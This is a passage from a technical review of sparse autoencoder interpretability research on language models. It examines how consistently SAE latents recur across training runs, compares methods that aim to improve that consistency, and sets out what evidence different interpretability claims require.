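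The shared fraction rises mostly because the dictionary is smaller. At most 2% of the larger dictionary's 16,384 latents are shared (about 330), compared with 35% of the smaller one's 1,699 (about 600). The number of shared latents therefore roughly doubles, or rises somewhat more, while the dictionary shrinks almost tenfold.

Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an SAE with about 1,500 latents and no penalty would learn much the same features as the penalized one. They did not train one, so it is unclear whether the penalty does more than set the number of latents. It could select better latents than a small SAE would learn, because the 1,699 that remain come from a much larger initial set. Training small SAEs without a penalty and comparing their agreement and explained variance with those of the penalized SAEs would settle this.

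Their evidence that the surviving latents are more useful is also weaker than it first appears. They tested steering, which means adding a latent's decoder vector to the model's activations while it generates text, and had another model judge whether the text became more related to the latent's description. The success rate was 6.3% for the ordinary SAE and 13.0% for the penalized one. But the test left out latents without a valid description, which excluded 115 of the 300 sampled from the penalized SAE and none of the 300 from the ordinary one. If those 115 count as failures, the penalized SAE's success rate is 8.0%.

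### Why agreement was so low without the penalty

A shared fraction under 2% is surprising, because Lim and colleagues found that 64% of latents were stable on the same layer of the same model. Their SAEs differ in several ways:

| | Jedryszek and Crook, no penalty | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 16,384 | 8,192 |
| *k* | 40 to 320 | 64 |
| Training tokens | Not stated | 1 billion |
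| Vectors that must match | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
| Agreement under that rule | Under 2% | 64% in both other runs |
| Mean maximum cosine of decoder vectors | At most 0.32 | 0.79 |

The stricter matching rule can't explain most of the gap, because the difference is still very large in the last row, which uses only decoder vectors for both studies. For 16,384 random directions in 512 dimensions, the mean maximum cosine would be about 0.18, so most latents in the unpenalized SAEs were little more similar to any latent in another run than would be expected by chance.

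Width alone is also an unlikely explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues found that doubling it from 16,384 to 32,768 raised the stable share at all three layers they tested in Pythia-160M. The smallest *k* in Jedryszek and Crook's experiment should, if anything, have given higher agreement than the *k* of 64 that Lim and colleagues used.

Short training could produce such a gap, since agreement between Lim and colleagues' runs was also low early in training.

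Untrained latents are another possible explanation, because Jedryszek and Crook count a latent as live if the cosine between its encoder and decoder vectors is above 0.1, whether or not it fires. In their SAEs, the two vectors start out pointing the same way, so a latent that never fires and never changes keeps a cosine of 1 and counts as live. All 16,384 latents of the unpenalized SAE were live by this definition. The penalty shrinks the encoder vector of a latent that never fires to zero, so the latent no longer counts.

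The comparison may therefore exclude untrained latents from the penalized SAEs but not from the ordinary ones. If 1,700 latents in an ordinary SAE matched at 0.8 and the rest at the chance level of 0.18, the average would be 0.24, within the range Jedryszek and Crook report. Counting how often each latent fires on held-out text would test this.

The baseline makes the penalty look more effective than it is. About half of the penalized SAEs' live latents (roughly 850 at *k* = 40) have a decoder counterpart above 0.7 in another run. Lim and colleagues' SAEs, trained without a penalty, have about 5,260 latents with a counterpart in both other runs. Adding an L2 penalty to their training recipe would better test whether the penalty helps.

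### Pooling latents from independent runs

Gerasimov and colleagues leave the training objective alone and combine the results of several runs instead. They build a new dictionary for GPT-2 in four steps:

1. Go through the latents of all source SAEs in order, and add a latent to the pool only if its cosine with every latent already there is below 0.7.
2. Estimate each pooled latent's reappearance probability from the source runs.
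3. Start a new SAE from the 16,384 latents with the highest probabilities.
4. Tune this SAE on about 2 million tokens.

This method passes the test for trivial agreement because the source SAEs start from different random weights, so a latent gets a high score only if several runs learn it independently.

The share of unstable latents falls as the number of source SAEs grows, and latents that recur often already dominate with as few as four sources. After tuning, explained variance is close to the 0.892 that an ordinary TopK SAE reaches in this set-up. Random selections from the pool reconstruct about as well or slightly worse, so high reappearance probability doesn't harm reconstruction but isn't necessary for it to be good.

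Four SAEBench scores, for which higher is better, show no consistent gain or loss:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Pooled SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing: detecting a known concept with one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a spurious correlation from a classifier | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Targeted perturbation: changing one concept without affecting others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

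The largest relative change is a 16% drop in targeted perturbation. Without scores from several pooled SAEs, it is hard to tell whether any of these differences is more than noise.

Tuning undoes some of the gain in agreement, because some latents drift towards directions that reappear less often across runs. The tuning loss measures only reconstruction, so it doesn't keep latents near the directions that other runs found. The tuning used 2 million tokens, 0.2% of the original training, so longer tuning might make the dictionary more like an ordinary one. Freezing the decoder vectors and tuning only the encoder would prevent the drift but make reconstruction somewhat worse.

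Pooling differs from the simpler ensembles in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025), which combines independently started SAEs through bagging and boosting. Gerasimov and colleagues describe naive bagging as simply joining the dictionaries. Ten SAEs with 16,384 latents each would give 163,840 latents, including about ten copies of each stable latent and all the unstable ones.

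Joining dictionaries raises agreement partly through size. If a latent appears in a fraction $p$ of runs, the chance of finding it in an ensemble of $n$ is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each run independently finds a latent with probability $p$, an ensemble of $n = 10$ runs has a 97% chance of including it when $p = 0.3$ and a 26% chance when $p = 0.03$. Two large ensembles can therefore share many latents that a single run would rarely find. Ensembling covers more of what the training procedure can learn, but it doesn't identify which latents are repeatable. Pooling identifies them and keeps the dictionary at its original width.

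A stricter test of pooling would use two non-overlapping sets of source SAEs. The 96 runs on GPT-2 are enough for nine such sets of ten. The pooled dictionaries would probably share the most stable latents and differ near the cutoff, because an estimate from ten runs of a probability of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.15.

### Agreement, reconstruction and compute

The methods with the most detailed results compare as follows:

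| Method | Agreement between runs | Reconstruction | Live latents | SAEs to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual feature regularization | Part of the loss, so not independent evidence | Better at small *k*, worse at *k* = 30 | Restarts SAEs with many inactive latents | 2 to 5 |
| Archetypal constraint | Higher with a shared start, lower with random starts | Nearly equal on DINOv2, much worse on Pythia-160M | Nearly all | 1, plus clustering |
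| Aligned training | Higher | Better | Nearly all | 1 |
| Whitened loss | Fewer unstable latents | Substantially worse | Not reported | 1 |
| L2 weight penalty | Higher than an unusually low baseline | No direct comparison at equal live width | About 10% at *k* = 40 | 1 |
| Pooling | Fewer unstable latents | Nearly equal | Not reported | At least 4 |

Gerasimov and colleagues found that, on GPT-2, changes to the SAE type or the loss usually raise agreement but worsen reconstruction. ReLU SAEs are the clearest case, and JumpReLU SAEs are an exception. Aligned training appears to improve both agreement and reconstruction, although its gain in agreement needs a test that accounts for dead latents. The identifiable SAE also had higher agreement than TopK on real activations.

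Pooling has the best evidence for reducing instability without worsening reconstruction, but that evidence comes from only one layer of GPT-2, and pooling takes several times as much compute. The compute for ten source runs could instead train a single SAE on ten times as many tokens, though doing so did little for the least repeatable latents on this layer.

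## What repeatability is needed for claims about a model

Checking whether a latent recurs requires training at least one more SAE. Whether that is worth the compute depends on the claim being made about the model being studied. Some researchers consider agreement between runs a basic requirement for using SAEs at all, while others only need the latents to be useful.

### The case for requiring agreement

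Song and colleagues want every evaluation of an SAE to include a consistency score, ideally broken down by how often latents fire. They argue that without consistency, other groups can't reuse the labels or replicate a finding by retraining. They also consider SAEs trained on private data, where readers see only the dictionary and the labels, not the texts behind those labels. For these readers, recurrence across runs is one of the few signs that a latent isn't an accident of a single run.

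Song and colleagues add that the field already relies on consistency, since steering, ablation and attempts to remove knowledge or bias from a model all treat the target latent as well defined. They accept that latents from one run are good enough for exploration, but want claims about causes or safety to be backed by a stated and tested level of stability. Some researchers care less about single latents than about circuits, the groups of connected latents through which a model computes something. Song and colleagues reply that a circuit is only as dependable as its parts. A rough calculation supports this. If a circuit has ten latents and each returns in 75% of runs, independently of the others, all ten return together in only about 6% of runs.

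Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum", given that people use SAEs to steer and oversee models. They argue that if independent runs differ, the method can't be reliably recovering the true features.

Paulo and Belrose respond to the same instability by claiming only that a sparse autoencoder gives a useful decomposition, rather than a list of the model's features. Song and colleagues reply that a decomposition is more useful when its parts are stable across runs. The two positions are compatible, because measuring stability doesn't require assuming that there is a unique list of features. They disagree about how much of the instability better training could remove.

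### What a missing counterpart rules out

A little geometry shows how far Nelson and colleagues' argument applies to a single latent. Suppose two runs each have a latent whose cosine with the same feature is $c$. The angle between the two latents is at most twice the angle between either one and the feature, so their cosine is at least

$$2c^2 - 1.$$

For $c = 0.95$, this is 0.81. If both runs recover a feature with a cosine of at least 0.92, their latents for it count as shared at the usual threshold of 0.7.

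If a latent has no counterpart in the other run, either it isn't that close to a feature or the other run failed to recover the feature. Only the first would be a fault in the latent. Disagreement between runs shows that the training procedure doesn't reliably find every feature, which is Nelson and colleagues' concern.

Average agreement between runs can also be low when SAEs recover the true directions well. Song and colleagues' SAEs with twice as many latents as true directions matched those directions better than they matched one another. The recovery score covers only the half of the latents that best match the true directions, while the score between runs covers all of them, so surplus latents can lower agreement between runs without affecting the recovery score.

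### Runs that agree on wrong latents

Agreement between runs isn't enough either, because training can push every run towards the same mistake. *Sparse but Wrong* shows such a push on toy data with five perpendicular features, an average of two active at a time. One feature, $f_0$, tends to occur together with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an average of two active latents recovered all five features. Another SAE, with an average of 1.8, started from the correct solution, but training moved it away, and the latents for the other four features each took on part of $f_0$. When $f_0$ tended to be absent when the others were present, those latents took on part of $-f_0$ instead.

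An SAE allowed too few active latents can reconstruct its inputs better with a wrong dictionary than with the correct one. *Sparse but Wrong* shows this in a toy model with 50 features, of which 11 are active on average. An SAE limited to five active latents learned a wrong dictionary with a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. The paper also proves, for perpendicular features and an SAE with tied encoder and decoder vectors, that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum when some inputs have more active features than the SAE may use.

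The paper doesn't match latents between seeds, so it doesn't establish that runs agree on the wrong ones. A smaller example shows that they can. Let *cat* and *car* be perpendicular directions of length one. Of all inputs, 20% contain only *cat*, 40% only *car*, 20% both and 20% neither. The SAE has two latents with tied vectors, and only one may fire on each input:

| First latent | Second latent | Average squared error |
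|---|---|---|
| *cat* | *car* | 0.200 |
| *cat*, tilted 32° towards *car* | *car* | 0.076 |
| *cat* | *car*, tilted 22.5° towards *cat* | 0.117 |

Every run that reaches the lowest error learns the same tilted *cat* latent. Another run might get stuck at the solution in the last row, which is a local minimum. Its latents would match those of the best solution at cosines of 0.85 and 0.92, so both would count as shared under the 0.7 rule. The shared fraction would then be 100%, even though no run had found the two features. Steering with the tilted latent would add 0.62 units of *car* for each unit of *cat*.

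SAEs trained on language models may or may not agree on mixtures like this. The mixing follows correlations in the data, which are the same in every run, so runs are more likely to agree. However, *Sparse but Wrong* also found that an SAE that starts training with too few active latents doesn't fully recover when the number is later raised to the correct value. Such SAEs seem to get stuck, and different runs could get stuck at different solutions.

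This also makes agreement a doubtful guide to choosing *k*, although Song and colleagues recommend PW-MCC for this. Their TopK SAEs on Gemma-2 2B agreed most at *k* = 80, well below the roughly 200 active latents that *Sparse but Wrong* favours for BatchTopK SAEs on the same layer. On Pythia-160M and GPT-2, agreement was highest at the smallest *k* tested, the kind of low value that *Sparse but Wrong* warns against.

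In another synthetic test by Song and colleagues, agreement between runs rose without better recovery of the true directions. They divided the same 800 true directions into increasing numbers of clusters and drew each input from a single cluster. Going from one cluster to 100 raised agreement between runs (PW-MCC) from 0.621 to 0.665, while the match with the true directions stayed at about 0.74. This is modest evidence because the data had only 20 dimensions, and even random directions score high in so few dimensions.

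### What different claims need

Much of the dispute goes away once one separates the claims that people make with SAEs:

| Claim | Does it need a matching latent in another run? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| This latent is a unit of the model | Yes, in nearly every run | Recurrence, also at other widths and sparsity levels, and tests for mixtures |
| This direction has this effect | No | Interventions with that vector and with control directions |
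| The model represents this concept | No, though other runs should preserve the information | Tests on labelled examples and on a random network |
| This layer or component matters | No | Interventions on the whole component |

Calling a latent a unit of the model implies that it isn't just the product of one of several equally good ways to divide up the activations. A latent that other runs replace with something else doesn't meet that standard. Recurring across runs is not enough, as the tilted *cat* latent shows, so the latent should ideally also reappear when *k* or the width changes.

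A claim about the effect of a direction needs much less repeatability across runs. A decoder vector is a fixed list of numbers, so adding it to the activations has the same effect whether or not another run would find that vector. Anyone with the published weights can repeat the experiment. Song and colleagues say that steering assumes consistency, but this is true only of broader claims, such as the claim that "the refusal latent" has this effect in anyone's SAE. Supporting that claim requires finding a counterpart in other runs and testing its effect, because Li found in ablation experiments that matched latents often differ in what they do.

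To claim that a model represents legal citations, one has to show that its activations distinguish them from other text. A second SAE might spread this information over several latents, none of which matches the first SAE's latent, even if the two SAEs agree on the subspace. A better test is therefore whether the second SAE's latents together predict the concept equally well. Claiming that the model *learned* the concept also requires a random network as a control.

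The opposite claim, that a model does not represent a concept, is much harder to support with SAEs. A latent that appears in 5% of runs has a 60% chance of appearing in none of ten dictionaries. Training a classifier on labelled activations is a better test, although a classifier can miss a concept too.

Researchers can test a claim about a whole layer or component without an SAE, by removing or replacing its output and measuring the change. When the evidence is a total over many latents, they can recompute the total with a second SAE and compare the two results without matching the SAEs' individual latents.

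### Stable effects without stable latents

In *PhysSAE*, effects appear to be stable even though latents are not. The study covers six differential equations, with three network seeds per equation and three SAE seeds per network. Between SAEs trained on the same network, only 1.5% of latents had a matched cosine above 0.7. The average matched cosine was 0.35, not far above the roughly 0.27 expected for nearest counterparts among random directions.

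The study measures a latent's effect by removing its contribution from the network's last hidden layer and finding the smallest share of the domain (all points in space and time) that contains 80% of the change in the output. The paper reports that this share is stable across seeds and infers that localized effects belong to the network rather than to one SAE.

However, the low cosines come from SAEs trained with different seeds on one network, while the stability claim concerns networks trained with different seeds. The published procedure uses only the first of the three SAEs for the interventions, so it provides no evidence that a second SAE on the same network would give the same effects. The stability is also hard to verify. The paper reports a standard deviation across networks below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the table it cites lists spreads of 0.11 to 0.33, apparently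 because they also include differences between concepts.

A stable share would in any case be weak evidence of a shared effect. The output is a linear function of the last hidden layer, so removing latent $k$ changes the output at position $x$ and time $t$ by

$$\Delta u(x,t) = z_k(x,t)\; W_{\text{out}}\,d_k.$$

The second factor is the same everywhere, so where the effect occurs depends only on where the latent fires. The decoder vector determines only the effect's size and sign. Two latents could each affect a fifth of the domain without affecting any of the same points.

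The study compares latents that track a physical quantity with control latents that have a similar average activation. The paper defines the difference so that a positive value means the tracking latent has the *more* spread-out effect. The difference is positive for four of the six equations, yet the paper counts these results as favourable.

*PhysSAE* gives better support to a claim about concepts. For every equation, some latent tracked a physical quantity, and the best correlations, averaged over the three networks, ranged from 0.68 to 0.94. The highest correlation was with $x - 30t$, in networks that solved their equation badly, and the paper concludes that they had still learned a basic property of the equation. But unless the time interval is very short, $x - 30t$ varies mostly with $t$, which is one of the network's two inputs. A latent might therefore track it in an untrained network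 too, and the paper does not include that control.

The study could test its main claim without training anything new by repeating the interventions with the other two SAEs on each network and comparing the changes in the output point by point.

### One seed for a whole collection

Paulo and Belrose learned in personal communication that the Gemma Scope SAEs all started from one seed. This may have inflated the good matches that Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) found when they applied the Hungarian algorithm to neighbouring layers.

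Two SAEs trained on adjacent layers can start from identical weights if they have the same seed and dimensions. Latent 500 at one layer then starts in the same direction as latent 500 at the next. The residual stream changes only gradually from layer to layer, so the two latents receive similar updates in training and could end up close together, even if they would have ended up far apart from different starting weights. Some of the matches may still reflect features that persist across layers, but results from a single seed can't distinguish these from matches caused by the shared starting weights.

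As with Ghosh and colleagues' SAEs, comparing the positions of matched latents is a partial check on whether the shared start influenced the result. With independent starts, about one matched pair would have the same position in both lists, so hundreds of such pairs would be clear evidence of that influence.

The shared seed also limits what users of the collection can learn about recurrence. Two of its SAEs with the same layer and width but different sparsity could too have started from the same weights, so they may not be independent runs. Paulo and Belrose have published all their trained SAEs, so anyone studying that MLP of Pythia-160M can look for a latent in runs with different seeds without training more SAEs.

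### What to report about a latent

For a claim that depends on a latent recurring, a report could give four things:

- **Runs.** How many further SAEs the researchers trained, and whether these differed in starting weights, data order, text or settings.
- **Criterion.** Which vectors they compared, how they matched them, the threshold, and the score that random directions would get.
- **Reappearance.** The number of runs with a counterpart, as a count and not only as a percentage.
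- **Effect.** How closely the effects of the counterparts agree with the original's, and what difference they tolerated.

The count matters because a few runs establish little. If a latent has a counterpart in every further run, its reappearance probability is, with 95% confidence, at least:

| Further runs | Lower limit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |

These limits don't account for what researchers already know about similar dictionaries. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main set-up on GPT-2, the chance that a randomly picked latent is stable rises from about 50% to 67% if it has a match in one further run, and falls to at most 10% if it doesn't. A single extra SAE is therefore better for identifying unstable latents than for confirming stable ones.

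Effects need their own test even when a latent returns every time, because small differences in direction and in firing compound.

A report on a latent might then read: "We trained ten more SAEs on the same text with different starting weights. Nine contain a counterpart with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7. For seven of the nine, removing the counterpart changes the output as removing the original does, with an error below 0.25."
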